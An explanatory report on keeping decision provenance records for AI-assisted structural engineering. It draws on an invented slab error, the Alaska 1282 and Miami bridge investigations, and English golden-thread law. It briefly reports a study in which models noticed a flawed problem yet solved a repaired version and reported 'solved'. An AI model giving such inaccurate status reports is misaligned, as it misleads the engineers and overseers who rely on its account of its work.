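# Decision provenance records for AI-assisted safety-critical engineering

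## What a decision provenance record is and what it is for

A decision provenance record documents how people reached a decision: the inputs, the tools used, the people involved, the checks they made and who accepted the result. Engineers have long kept parts of this record in calculation sheets and numbered drawing revisions. The subject has become pressing in safety-critical engineering, where an error can kill, because AI systems now do some of the work that those papers used to document. When a structure fails, investigators have to establish what the AI system contributed and what people did with its output, often years later and from whatever the firm happened to keep.

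An AI-assisted decision is any engineering decision in which someone used an AI system's output, whether or not they changed it first. The definition must include changed output because an engineer who rewrites most of an AI-drafted calculation may still keep the number the decision depends on.

### How engineers use AI

Most of these systems are built on large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and then produce new text, including formulas and computer code, in response to a request. The request and any attached files are called the prompt. An AI agent works towards a goal in a series of steps and can operate other software along the way. GIRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Error Reduction* (2025), a report from a British body that campaigns against construction errors, compares a website that lists flights with an agent that plans and books the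 whole trip. In engineering, a chatbot might quote a formula, while an agent might build a structural model, run the analysis program and write up the results.

The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* lists engineers' everyday uses of AI: finding design codes, helping to create finite element models (computer models that divide a structure into small pieces to calculate the forces in it), designing individual beams or columns, and writing reports. Storey, Sawhney and Pitman (2026), in *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026*, point to the compliance work that the UK's new building-safety approvals have created as an obvious early use for AI.

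A survey for RICS, the surveyors' professional body, found that around two-thirds of construction respondents used AI in some part of their work in early 2026, up from just over half of respondents a year earlier. Much of this use was tentative, with 39% reporting early pilots and 19% reporting regular use in specific processes. Arup's *Architects and engineers relying daily on AI to design cities and infrastructure* gives a much higher figure for regular use, with 36% of engineers, architects and city planners relying on AI every day. The surveys asked different people different questions, and Arup counted large simulations and evolutionary algorithms as AI. Part of the gap may still be real, since an organisation can describe itself as running a pilot while its staff use AI daily.

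Much of this AI also comes built into software that engineers already have. NCSEA's *Structural engineering report explores the future of AI adoption, workforce and teams*, on research among American structural engineers, describes relying on these features as a common approach. This complicates record-keeping, because engineers who never made a separate choice to use AI are unlikely to note that they used it.

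Agents that do larger pieces of work have so far appeared mainly in research. In *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents turn written descriptions of building frames into input files for three widely used analysis programs. On each of 20 problems, at least 90% of runs produced a correct file. In *Vibe Building*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied agents to the structure of whole buildings. A language model proposes changes, and a physics program calculates whether the design meets the building code. When a language model did this check instead, 58% of the designs it accepted broke the code. A record of such a design is therefore of little use unless it identifies who or what accepted the design, and on what basis.

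### An invented example

The following case is invented. A design team is working on a tall residential building whose flat concrete floors rest directly on columns. A column can break through the slab of such a floor with little warning, a failure called punching shear. Engineers prevent it by making the slab thicker or adding extra steel (shear reinforcement) around the column.

An AI assistant checks one column and takes the slab depth from a superseded drawing. The other inputs are correct. The column measures 400 by 400 mm and carries 1,200 kN, and a factor of 1.15 accounts for the load passing unevenly into the column. The slab has 1% reinforcement and a concrete strength of 35 MPa.

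The formulas come from the first generation of Eurocode 2, the European standard for concrete structures. They depend heavily on the effective depth *d*, the distance from the compressed face of the slab to the centre of the main steel near the opposite face. The engineer imagines a surface cutting through the slab all the way round the column, at a distance of 2*d* from it. The length of that surface is the four sides of the column plus four rounded corners, which together make a full circle of radius 2*d*:

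*u* = 4 × 400 + 4π*d*

The shear stress on the surface is the load divided by its area:

stress = 1.15 × 1,200,000 / (*u* × *d*)

The slab can resist this much without shear reinforcement:

resistance = 0.12 × (1 + √(200/*d*)) × (100 × 0.01 × 35)^(1/3)

Lengths are in millimetres, the load is in newtons and the stresses come out in MPa.

| Invented slab | Superseded drawing | Current drawing |
|---|---|---|
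| Effective depth *d* | 360 mm | 260 mm |
| Length *u* | 6,124 mm | 4,867 mm |
| Shear stress | 0.63 MPa | 1.09 MPa |
| Resistance | 0.69 MPa | 0.74 MPa |
| Outcome | No shear reinforcement needed | Unsafe without shear reinforcement |

The standard allows a slightly higher stress in a thinner slab, so the resistance goes up. But the area that carries the load shrinks by 43%. The check that seemed to pass with about 9% to spare fails by 48%. An engineer approves the result, and the construction drawings go out with no shear reinforcement at that column.

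In June 2025, the Institution of Structural Engineers' guidance *Calculation models* warned that language models could not reliably perform calculations. That warning is now dated. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports that four of the models tested solved all 52 standard mechanics problems. The models were less reliable when one changed value or assumption made the situation physically impossible. Three recent models failed to reject the flawed problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model mentioned the flaw but then solved a repaired version of the problem and gave its status as "solved". A firm that stores only the final status of each check would lose all 11 warnings.

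The error in the invented slab is harder to catch than the ones in that test, because 360 mm is a possible depth, though not the depth of this floor. The Institution of Structural Engineers advises checking that formulas are genuine and references are real, but those checks would not expose this error. Someone has to compare the input with the current drawing.

Mistakes like this predate language models. *Digital reflections* (Lockhart, 2026) describes a review of more than 900 confidential reports on structural safety, of which 43% involved digital processes and 22% involved calculation errors.

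### Tracing a decision through data

*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) takes its central term from data management, where the provenance of a piece of data is the history of where it came from, where it went and how it was processed. Scientists record provenance so that others can repeat a computation. The paper proposes doing the same for decisions, by tracing the chain of inputs that led to a decision, the decision itself and its effects. It focuses on systems made up of other systems and run by several organisations, where people usually lose track of data once it crosses a boundary. For instance, a faulty sensor can cause disruption far away, where nothing shows that the sensor was the cause.

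In the invented example, the faulty input is a drawing. An investigator working backwards would go from the approved result to the calculation, then to the figure of 360 mm, and then to the drawing revision and the person or system that supplied it. It is easier to forget to trace forwards, to other work the error may have affected. The same result went into the reinforcement drawings, and the assistant may have read the same old revision when it checked other columns. A firm that can trace forwards knows which floors to recheck before anyone is hurt.

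Software can record much of this automatically in an event log, a time-ordered list of actions. Singh and colleagues accept that software cannot capture everything, and note that someone has to enter the intentions and thoughts of staff, for example, by hand. For the invented slab, a log could show which file the assistant opened, but not why the engineer believed the drawing was current. That belongs in the rationale, the stated reasons for a decision, including the options rejected.

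An unbroken chain of records can still contain errors. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system built around an evidence chain, the linked models, program runs and validation records that support an engineering result. They tested the system on standard analysis tasks, both in full and with its specialised engineering guidance switched off. Without the guidance, 87% of runs passed the check on the structural model file, but only 25% contained a model that matched the reference structure. An auditor who checked only that the files were present would have missed the mismatches. The chain is useful because a person who suspects an error can use it to find where the error entered.

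### Adding people and organisations

A trace of data leaves out much of what people did around it. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) widened the idea to cover this and called it reviewability. Their framework covers commissioning, building, using and later investigating a system, including steps such as procurement, staff training and audit. One obstacle they describe is "unwitting opacity", where the people in charge do not think to record organisational matters, perhaps because they do not realise that anyone will need the records. For example, a firm's decision to let staff use an assistant for structural checks is likely to go unrecorded, as is the time it allowed them for checking.

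Reviewability is modelled on English administrative law, under which courts examine the decisions of public bodies, mostly asking whether the process was sound rather than whether the outcome was right. Two of its principles closely fit the invented slab. A decision-maker may take advice but may not hand the decision over entirely, and may not rely on factually wrong information.

However, the idea borrowed from Cobbe and colleagues only partly fits engineering. They were writing about decisions on people and organisations, such as who gets a loan or a welfare payment, which may have no agreed right answer to test against. The invented slab does have a right answer, 1.09 MPa against 0.74 MPa. An investigator of a structural failure needs to judge the result as well as the process, so an engineering record must contain enough information for another engineer to redo the calculation.

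Two of their practical points apply here unchanged. First, the record must capture what actually happened, because daily practice tends to drift from written procedure. A manual that requires engineers to confirm the drawing revision is no evidence that a particular engineer did so. Second, recording everything is a mistake, because it takes up storage, endangers privacy and can overwhelm the reader. They would keep information that is accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the people who may demand an account. For higher-risk buildings, English law already prescribes some of the content through the golden thread, the digital safety information that must be kept throughout a building's life by its dutyholders, those with legal duties for its safety.

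### Four meanings of "responsible"

When people ask who was responsible for a failure, they may mean who caused it, who had a duty to prevent it, who must answer for the decision, or who owes compensation. Singh and colleagues distinguish owing an explanation from owing restitution. Engineering failures require separating all four questions, because a record is much better evidence for some than for others.

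A record can connect the superseded drawing to the calculation, and the calculation to the missing steel. Determining whether the steel would have saved the invented slab requires new calculations and physical evidence, such as the strength of the concrete as poured and the actual load on the floor. Causing the outcome is also different from being at fault for it.

Contracts and appointment letters name the people who had a duty to check the design, and a good record includes or points to these documents. What that duty required is a matter of judgement. Someone has to use professional standards to decide whether a competent engineer would have compared revision numbers before approving the check, and the question may end up in court.

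A decision provenance record is strongest as evidence of who answers for a decision. Cobbe and colleagues describe accountability as a relationship in which one party gives an account and another can question it and impose consequences. Sign-off, the act by which a named person accepts responsibility for a decision, identifies the party that gives the account, and the record can fix the name, the date and the exact version accepted. That party is always a person or an organisation. The Institution of Structural Engineers similarly holds whoever used a language model to create a piece of work responsible for its quality. However, a signature is weak evidence of reliance, which is how far the decision depended on an AI output that nobody independently checked.

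Whether someone owes compensation depends on contract terms, negligence law and insurance, and a firm may have to pay for an employee's mistake even if the firm itself made none. A record can help locate a breach of contract. It can also clear people by preserving evidence that they acted properly.

In a single failure, these four can fall to different parties. In the invented example, the AI assistant is among the causes, but it holds no duty and cannot be made to answer or pay. The engineer who approved the check must answer for it, and the employer may have to pay. Whoever left the old drawing where the assistant could find it may not have signed anything.

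### What an investigator would want to know

Suppose the slab in this invented example later fails. The investigator begins with a drawing that shows no shear reinforcement and an approval with an engineer's name on it, and first compares the date of the assistant's check with the date of the current drawing. If the current drawing already existed when the assistant ran its check, the team used the wrong input. If the drawing was issued afterwards, the check was correct when it was run, and whoever changed the slab without asking for a new check is at fault.

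The investigator would also want to know how the old drawing reached the assistant. A person may have attached it to the prompt, or the assistant may have picked it from a project folder that held both revisions. The investigator would want the prompt and the whole reply, because the assistant may have named the revision it used or included a caveat that nobody read. The investigator would also want the model version and any standing instructions the firm had given it.

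The hardest questions are about the engineer. Did the approval screen show the full calculation, or one line stating that the column needed no shear reinforcement? Did the engineer compare the 360 mm with anything, and did a second person check the column without using the same assistant? How much time did the engineer have, and how many other columns came up for approval that day? The investigator would also need to know which other columns the assistant checked from the same drawing, and would need to know quickly if people are still living in the building.

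## What accident investigators need to find out

Accident investigators ask questions like those about the invented slab after almost every technical failure, and their methods are a good guide to what a record must contain. They first secure anything that could disappear, such as wreckage, recordings and computer files, and use it to build a timeline of who did what and when. They then identify the checks that should have caught the error and ask why each one failed. To answer that, they often have to look beyond the person who made the mistake to the training, instructions and time that person had.

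### Investigators, courts and regulators

In aviation, the international rules for accident investigation are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel. Annex 13 makes preventing accidents the "sole objective" of a safety investigation and adds that "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability", as quoted in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022). Under ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), any proceedings about blame must be separate. The usual reasoning is that witnesses speak more freely to someone who is not building a case against them. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* describes a preliminary report within 30 days and, ideally, a public final report within 12 months, so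 a record that takes months to find is of limited use.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, follows the same principle on roads and railways. According to the NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), the board does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. A claimant can still ask a court for the firm's own emails and calculations.

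Courts need to know whether someone breached a duty or broke a law. Regulators decide, among other things, whether a firm or a person may keep doing the work. The NTSB cannot issue sanctions, as the Miami Herald noted in its coverage of the bridge report, but other parts of government can. CBS News' *FIU bridge collapse leads to legal fight* reports that in 2021 the bridge's designer lost access to federally funded projects until 2029. A federal judge had refused to block an earlier suspension of the firm and its engineer in charge, according to ENR's *Judge Rejects FIGG's Motion to Halt 10-Year Debarment*.

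In practice, safety investigations are not always kept separate from judicial proceedings. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says parallel criminal or judicial proceedings are the most common reason air accident reports are late, because some states suspend the safety investigation or restrict its access to evidence. ICAO (2026) has adopted new standards to stop conflicts of interest from halting or compromising investigations, but they are not due to apply until November 2028.

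Annex 13 covers only aircraft. If the slab in the invented example fell, the police, a regulator and an insurer's engineer might all want the same record for different purposes, and the people who write it cannot know who will read it first. They do best to write down facts, such as which drawing they used and who looked at the result, and leave questions of fault to others.

### The door plug on flight 1282

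On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9, about six minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening for an emergency exit the airline does not need. Four bolts stop the plug from sliding upwards and out of line with the fittings that hold it in against the cabin pressure.

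NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) describes how investigators determined where the door plug's four bolts were removed. The edges of the bolt holes lacked the damage that bolts would have caused if the plug had torn past them, so the bolts were already missing when the plug began to move. Faint outlines left by washers showed that the holes had once held bolts, and Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselage, had a record of installing all four in July 2023. Someone must therefore have removed them at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, where the fuselage arrived on 31 August.

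On 1 September, Boeing staff found five faulty rivets next to the plug. Spirit's repair team could not replace them until Boeing staff opened the plug, which meant taking out the bolts. Boeing's rules required a removal record for this, an entry in the production system that lists the steps for putting a part back and the signatures each step needs, but nobody had made one. Seventeen people from Boeing's production line gave interviews and others gave written statements, but none of them said they knew who had opened or closed the plug, and the NTSB never found out.

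Investigators had to rebuild the timeline from other sources. One of the most useful was a tracker staff used to ask each other for help, which Boeing did not count as a production record. Investigators combined it with badge logs, emails, timecards, interviews and a photograph from a text message.

| September 2023 | Evidence | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Production system | Five rivets needed repair |
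| 17th, 18:15 | Tracker | A manager had discussed access with the door manager; any removal needed a record first |
| 18th, 07:00 | Tracker | The door manager said a mechanic was opening the "door" |
| 18th, morning | Badge log | The door manager, a team lead and three door workers had entered the fuselage |
| 18th, second shift | Interview | A technician had found the plug open and strapped it up out of the way |
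| 19th, 17:09 | Combined evidence | The plug was still open |
| 19th, about 18:39 | Photograph in a text message | The plug was closed, with no bolts in the three places visible |
| 20th | Production system | An inspector signed off the job that had led to the repair |

Boeing allowed only its door team to close a door plug, but nobody from that team was on shift when someone closed this one. Three and a half months before the accident, people discussing how to refit the cabin interior exchanged a photograph that showed the bolts were missing.

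These sources had limits. A badge log shows who entered the fuselage but not what they did there, and staff did not usually badge in to their normal work area. Boeing kept its factory video for only 30 days, so the footage was gone long before anyone needed it. The cockpit voice recorder had overwritten its audio of the accident.

The gaps also led to guesses. In June 2024, Boeing's senior vice president of quality told reporters that the crew who move aircraft out of the factory had closed the plug. At the NTSB's hearing in August, she agreed that the interviews had not shown who closed it.

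### Why nobody noticed the missing record

The inspector who signed off the job on 20 September told investigators that she had not looked at the aircraft. She had confirmed that someone had signed for every step of the rivet repair. Boeing's software would not accept a final sign-off while a linked task was open, but nobody had created a task for putting the bolts back, so the software did not block the sign-off. The cabin panels already covered the plug when she signed.

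A missing entry is harder to catch than a wrong one because it gives a checker nothing to compare with the aircraft and no reason to look. Boeing did not discover that this entry was missing until after the accident. A search of its production system then found 62 documented openings or removals of such plugs since 2018, all with removal records, but it could not find openings that nobody had documented. The better evidence is that airlines inspected nearly all of the 171 affected 737-9s and found the bolts in place on each one they inspected.

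To find a missing record, someone has to compare the records with a list from another source. The structural model of the invented slab contains every column, so a simple program could report any column without a check on file.

The NTSB put much of the blame for the missing record on Boeing's instruction for making one. The instruction was more than 50 pages long, linked to further instructions, and listed more cases where a record was unnecessary than where one was required. Boeing revised it substantially 11 times between 2013 and 2023. One executive said that when staff failed to follow it, the company clarified it or added information, and over time it became harder to use. From 2018 to 2023 the instruction came up in 16 compliance issues, of which Boeing disclosed nine and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, raised seven. The FAA accepted Boeing's corrections.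 The FAA's own audits at Renton in the year to September 2023 listed 68 alleged breaches, none of which referred to the instruction.

Inexperience probably mattered too. Plugs were rarely opened, and the worker who usually opened them, who had about 25 years' experience, was on leave on both days. The four colleagues investigators interviewed had each worked on these doors for less than two years and had never opened a plug. Boeing kept no record of which tasks each door worker had practised.

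However, all of the door workers interviewed had made removal records before, so the length of the instruction may not fully explain the missing record. Nobody knows who opened the plug, so it is unclear whether that person misread the rule, forgot it or had never learned it. The evidence that the instruction caused this particular omission is circumstantial, but ten years of similar failures are strong evidence that it did not work in general. An engineering firm that adds another page of instructions for every gap in its records can expect the same result.

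Boeing and Spirit have since designed a safeguard that does not depend on paperwork. Extra catches would hold the plug down even without the bolts, and workers could not fit the cabin panels unless the catches were engaged. Cords would also keep any removed bolts hanging in plain view. A rough equivalent for the invented slab would be software that blocks the release of a reinforcement drawing while the depth in the check differs from the depth on the current drawing.

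### A bridge collapse with most of the papers intact

On 15 March 2018, an unfinished pedestrian bridge at Florida International University in Miami fell onto a road open to traffic, killing six people. FIGG Bridge Engineers designed the bridge, and a second firm, Louis Berger, carried out the independent peer review that the state required. This time investigators had the calculations, the results of the computer models, years of correspondence and many photographs.

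The bridge was a concrete truss, with a single row of slanting and upright members joining the deck to the roof. Near the north end, one slanting member pushed outwards along the deck, and the joint at its foot had to stop it from sliding. With the values that FIGG chose for the roughness and bond of the concrete, the standard American formula for the joint's resistance comes down to this:

resistance = 0.9 × (steel area × steel strength + clamping force)

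The clamping force presses the two surfaces of the joint together. When FIGG calculated this force, it multiplied the bridge's weight by 1.25 and included temporary loads such as pedestrians. Engineers normally increase the weight to be cautious, because a heavier bridge puts more force on its joints. In this formula, the extra weight increased the calculated clamping force, which made the joint seem stronger than it was. The NTSB could identify the mistake because the calculation had survived.

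FIGG's estimate of the sliding force was also far too low. One of the firm's four computer models, of the completed bridge, gave a force of about 2,000 kips at this joint (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force, or about 4.4 kN). The two models that FIGG relied on gave less than 1,000 kips. After the collapse, four staff at the Federal Highway Administration each modelled the bridge as it stood that day, using different software, and got results between 1,806 and 1,846 kips. The NTSB did not test the accuracy of FIGG's higher figure, but the firm's own files plainly contained a warning that its estimate might be too low.

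Investigators could not find out why FIGG had set that figure aside, because the firm gave no rationale. Its calculations were also least detailed for the stage of construction at which the bridge fell, so the federal engineers could not trace exactly where the low force had come from. They had to redo the analysis to show how large the error was.

The documents were more revealing about the peer review. Louis Berger first offered to do it for $110,000 in ten weeks, while two rivals bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then cut its price to $61,000 and its time to seven weeks, and FIGG confirmed by email that the scope of the work had not changed. After the collapse, the engineer who did the review told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the two firms had not agreed on the time and money. Output files from his software confirmed that he had modelled the finished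 bridge as a single structure, without its joints or construction stages.

Louis Berger nevertheless signed letters certifying that the plans met state and federal requirements. Anyone who read only those letters would have assumed that a second firm had checked the joint that failed. The state transport department also had a 2013 letter on file refusing Louis Berger approval for this type of work, but its website had mistakenly listed the firm as approved. The NTSB named FIGG's calculation errors as the probable cause of the collapse and the inadequate peer review as a contributing factor.

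The correspondence continued until the morning of the collapse. Photographs showed cracks more than 40 times wider than engineers generally accept in reinforced concrete, but FIGG insisted in emails that there was no safety issue. On 15 March the parties met to discuss the cracks, and two firms wrote minutes. According to the minutes by Bolton, Perez, the firm inspecting the construction, FIGG's engineer remarked that "the cracks look more significant in person than on the photographs". FIGG's minutes omit the remark and include the statement that "no one expressed concern with safety of the span". Investigators with only FIGG's minutes would have had a misleading picture of the meeting. The bridge fell on the afternoon of the meeting, just after workers had retightened steel rods in the member above the cracked joint. FIGG had proposed the retightening as a remedy, and no independent engineer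 had reviewed it.

### Ten questions for a record

Investigators could not establish who had acted at Renton. In Miami they knew who had, but not why the firm had preferred the wrong figure. A decision provenance record should let an outsider answer ten questions, some raised by the invented slab and others by the two accidents.

1. Should there be a record here, and is there one? For the slab, the columns in the structural model would settle this.
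2. What did the team decide, and for which stage of the structure's life? The check might cover the occupied building but not the months when the contractor stacked materials on the floor.
3. Which inputs did the decision rest on, and were they current at the time? For the slab, this comes down to the superseded drawing.
4. Who or what carried out each step? If several engineers share one login to the AI assistant, the event log will be little more use than the badge log at Renton.
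5. What other results did the team have, and why did it reject them? Suppose an earlier hand calculation had used 260 mm and failed. The record should include that result and the reason for setting it aside.
6. What did each check cover? A second engineer may have gone through the arithmetic without opening the drawing, and the word "checked" would conceal this.
7. Could the checker have found this error? That depends on skill, time and independence. A second AI assistant reading from the same project folder might well have picked up the same old drawing.
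8. What warnings came up, and how did people respond? Besides any caveat in the assistant's reply, a worker on site may have asked why one column had no shear reinforcement when its neighbours did.
9. Who accepted the result, and what had they looked at? A name and a date answer only the first half of this.
10. What changed later, and did anyone check again? The new slab depth, for instance, called for fresh checks.

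Software can record file versions, times and user accounts with little help. People usually have to write down their reasons and doubts themselves, and how willing they are to do so depends partly on how they expect others to judge them later.

### Judging a decision after the failure

People who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how foreseeable the outcome was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. An investigator who knows that the slab fell will see 360 mm as an obvious mistake, when to the engineer it was one plausible number among many.

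Investigators can guard against unfair blame by testing what people could have noticed. The door plug on flight 1282 had crept upwards during earlier flights, but NTSB investigators concluded that a pilot could not readily have detected this when walking round the aircraft. They used the intact plug on the other side for comparison and found that the gap would have been at most about half an inch wider than normal, a subtle difference from the ground. Investigators of the slab could run a similar test by showing other engineers the same approval screen, mixed in with correct checks, and counting how many caught the wrong depth. They could do this only if the firm had kept the screen as the engineer saw it.

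Evidence from before the failure also helps. In the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), the board's chairwoman said that the underlying problems "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA". The 11 revisions and 16 compliance issues all came before the accident, and they support a judgment that might otherwise be hindsight. To guard against hindsight, a firm also needs records of ordinary decisions as well as failed ones. If the engineer approved hundreds of sound checks in the same way, the investigator should examine the approval process before concluding that the engineer was unusually careless.

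### Blame and candour

Detailed records may also make people write less. An engineer who expects a lawyer to read every note has a reason to leave out a doubt, or to raise it by phone.

Most of the Boeing production staff whom the NTSB interviewed were comfortable taking concerns to their managers, but one manager had some fear of reprisal for reporting problems. A door team lead did not trust the reporting system to be anonymous, and he felt exposed to reprisal while the company was trying to find out who had opened the plug. These accounts do not show that anyone stayed silent out of fear. Investigators spoke to a small part of the workforce, and some of those people may not have known or remembered what happened.

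The usual answer is a just culture, an idea the NTSB takes partly from the psychologist James Reason. An organisation with a just culture treats honest mistakes as a chance to learn, encourages people to report them, and clearly distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. In the invented example, an engineer who misread a revision number would help fix the process, while one who backdated a check would face discipline.

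This answer is only partly convincing. Boeing's executives had signed a policy promising a just culture, but some staff were still afraid. An employer also cannot promise what it does not control, such as whether a court will order it to hand over its records. Regulators can help by offering protection themselves. The FAA takes no enforcement action over an apparent breach if the company reports it promptly, the FAA accepts the report, and the company quickly fixes the problem. Boeing disclosed the nine issues through this scheme, though reporting them did not cure the problem.

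Firms should at least tell engineers in advance who may read their notes and what kind of conduct will lead to discipline. They can also point out that keeping no record is risky. The missing removal record may have protected whoever opened the door plug, but it left the rest of the door team under suspicion, and a Boeing executive publicly named another crew even though the evidence did not identify them.

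## What the golden thread rules require

English law already covers several of these ten questions for tall residential buildings. It requires particular people to keep safety information from the design stage onwards and to record their reasons before changing an approved design. The rules date from 2022 to 2024 and were made in response to a fire. Nobody wrote them with AI in mind, so they are a fair test of what a reader could learn from an ordinary legal record about an AI system's part in a decision.

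### Grenfell Tower and the Hackitt review

On 14 June 2017, fire spread over the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A refurbishment finished the year before had covered the tower in combustible cladding. The government asked Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer and former chair of the Health and Safety Executive, to review building regulations and fire safety. In her final report, in 2018, she described building records as often incomplete, or kept on paper and inaccessible to the people who needed them. She proposed a golden thread of information as the remedy, which Davies, in *All change*, describes as a headline of the review. In *Defining the golden thread*, Davies explains that it meant a digital standard of record-keeping for these buildings.

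The final report of the public inquiry into the fire, published in September 2024, found that everyone involved in choosing the outside wall's materials thought someone else was responsible for making sure they were safe. The fire safety strategy for the refurbishment had a similar gap. In 2013 the project's fire engineers, Exova, wrote that the proposed changes would have no adverse effect on the spread of fire over the outside of the building, and promised to confirm this with an analysis in a later issue of their report. They never produced that issue, and nobody else made sure they did. Anyone who found only the 2013 report in the file could have mistaken it for an expert's approval.

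The *Building Safety Act 2022* and the regulations made under it and under older building law assign each record-keeping duty to a particular dutyholder. A firm therefore has less reason to assume that someone else is keeping the records.

### Who has to keep what

The rules apply to higher-risk buildings. In England, these are buildings with at least two homes that are at least 18 metres tall or have at least seven storeys, according to the explanatory note to *The Higher-Risk Buildings (Keeping and Provision of Information etc.) (England) Regulations 2024*. The rules do not cover hotels. According to Build UK, they cover the design and construction of hospitals and care homes of this height, but the owners do not have to register these buildings for occupation. The building in the invented example is tall enough to count.

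A project needs the Building Safety Regulator's approval at two points after planning permission. At gateway 2 the regulator decides whether construction may start. At gateway 3 it decides whether the finished building complies and people can move in. *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023* (the procedures regulations) cover the period up to completion. Section 88 of the Act and the 2024 regulations cover the occupied building.

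| Stage | Who is responsible | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| Design, up to gateway 2 | The client, with designs from the principal designer | Plans, a statement of how the design complies, a fire and emergency file, and plans for controlling construction and changes |
| Construction | The client; the principal contractor for the change control log | Approved documents and the evidence behind them, revised and earlier versions, change records, reports of dangerous errors |
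| Completion, at gateway 3 | The client | Plans of the building as built, the full change control log, signed declarations from the principal designer and principal contractor |
| Occupation | The accountable person | The completion documents, plans, information on the approach to the design, structural assessments, the safety case report |

The client is whoever the project is for, often a developer. The principal designer leads the design, and the principal contractor leads the building work. An accountable person is a dutyholder for an occupied building, typically its owner or a management company. Section 88 requires accountable persons to keep the information up to date so far as possible. They must also obtain anything on the list that they do not hold, unless that is impracticable.

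The client must hand over the files, with their filing structure and index intact, by the day the work is complete. The accountable person then confirms in writing that they can open the information and that it is enough to understand, operate and maintain the building. If a developer sells the project partway through, it has 14 days to give the new client a copy of the golden thread. The new client has 28 days to tell the regulator whether the copy arrived.

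However, the client has to hand over less than it has to keep. Once the regulator approves the design, the client's files must include "all the evidence recorded to show compliance" with building regulations, which would naturally include structural calculations. The handover package consists of the gateway 3 application and the documents that must accompany it, including any plans needed to show that the work complied, but the regulations do not list the calculations behind those plans. The 2024 regulations do require accountable persons to keep recorded information about "the approach taken in designing the building". It is arguable whether that phrase covers a check on one column, so an owner who wants the calculations would do well to ask for them in the contract.

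Breaking the procedures regulations is generally a crime under the Building Act 1984, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison and an unlimited fine. In an occupied building, the regulator can serve a compliance notice on an accountable person who neglects these duties, and ignoring the notice without a reasonable excuse carries the same maximum penalty. Knowingly giving the regulator false information is a separate offence.

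### How change control works

Change control is the part of the regime closest to a decision provenance record. Once the regulator has approved the design, the team may not depart from the approved plans, or from the procedures in the approved documents, until the client has ensured that the change is recorded in the change control log and that every approved document it affects has been revised.

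The procedures regulations list what the entry must contain. The right-hand column below gives an invented example in which the designers thinned the slab after approval and the engineer then relied on the AI assistant's check.

| Required in the log | Invented entry for the slab |
|---|---|
| Name of the individual recording the change | The contractor's document controller |
| Description of the change | Effective depth reduced from 360 mm to 260 mm |
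| Reasons for it | More room for pipes and ducts below the slab |
| Category of change | Major |
| Name and occupation of each person whose advice the team sought, with a summary of the advice | Structural engineer: no shear reinforcement needed at this column |
| Approved documents affected, with confirmation that revised versions exist | Structural drawings, revised |
| Explanation of how the work will still comply | The engineer has checked the columns for punching shear |

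The next step depends on the category of change. A recordable change, such as swapping one product for another that meets the same design specification, needs only the log entry and the revised documents. For a notifiable change, such as a new layout inside a flat, the client must tell the regulator before the work starts. Any change to the structural design or the loads on the structure is a major change, and the client must apply for approval. The application includes the reasons, the advice, the explanation of compliance and the revised documents. The regulator has six weeks to decide, or longer if the client agrees, and the work cannot start without its approval.

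The client must also copy the log entry into the golden thread as soon as practicable. If the team drops the proposal, the client notes this there, so a record of some abandoned ideas survives. This rule would not have helped the investigators in Miami, because FIGG's higher estimate of the sliding force was a rejected result, not a proposed change. The regulations require a record of the reasons for a change but not of the alternatives the team considered.

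The requirements have other gaps. The log must name the person who wrote the entry, but that person may be a clerk with no part in the decision. A recordable change needs no signature, although the client signs the application for a major change. The list also omits a date, though a separate rule requires the client to record when anyone alters golden thread information.

The procedure also depends on someone recognising that a piece of work counts as a change. A site team could thin a slab without recording it, just as work on the door plug at Renton went unrecorded. Gateway 3 provides a partial safeguard because the regulator must inspect the finished building before it decides. An inspector could compare the visible work with the plans, but could not see the steel inside the concrete.

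### Standards for the information

During construction, the client must keep the golden thread in electronic form and be able to transfer it without losing or corrupting anything. The information must be accurate, up to date, secure from unauthorised access and intelligible to its intended readers, with a key to any data that needs one. It must use consistent terms as far as is reasonably practicable. Anyone who changes it must follow a procedure that records their name and the date. *The Higher-Risk Buildings (Management of Safety Risks etc) (England) Regulations 2023* set similar standards for occupied buildings.

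The accuracy requirement could lead someone tidying the files to replace a wrong calculation with a correct one, leaving an investigator with no sign that the building was built using the wrong figure. The procedures regulations address this by counting previous versions of updated documents as part of the golden thread. The rules for occupied buildings are less strict. When an owner updates the floor plans that fire safety law requires, for example, the golden thread no longer has to include the earlier ones. An accountable person may also keep only the latest of several structural reports on the same part of a building, provided it contains everything needed to manage the risks.

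Traceable edits are useful, but they rely on people following the procedure. These standards do not require the files to be tamper-evident, meaning stored so that a later change can be detected even if someone bypasses the procedure.

### The invented slab under these rules

Suppose the invented slab fails five years after people move in, and everyone has kept the golden thread exactly as the law requires. The plans of the finished building show a thin slab with no shear reinforcement at the column. If the designers thinned it after approval, the log contains their reasons, the engineer's name and a statement that the columns had passed. If an investigator can also obtain the calculation, and it lists its inputs, they could compare the 360 mm figure with the drawing and find the error in an afternoon.

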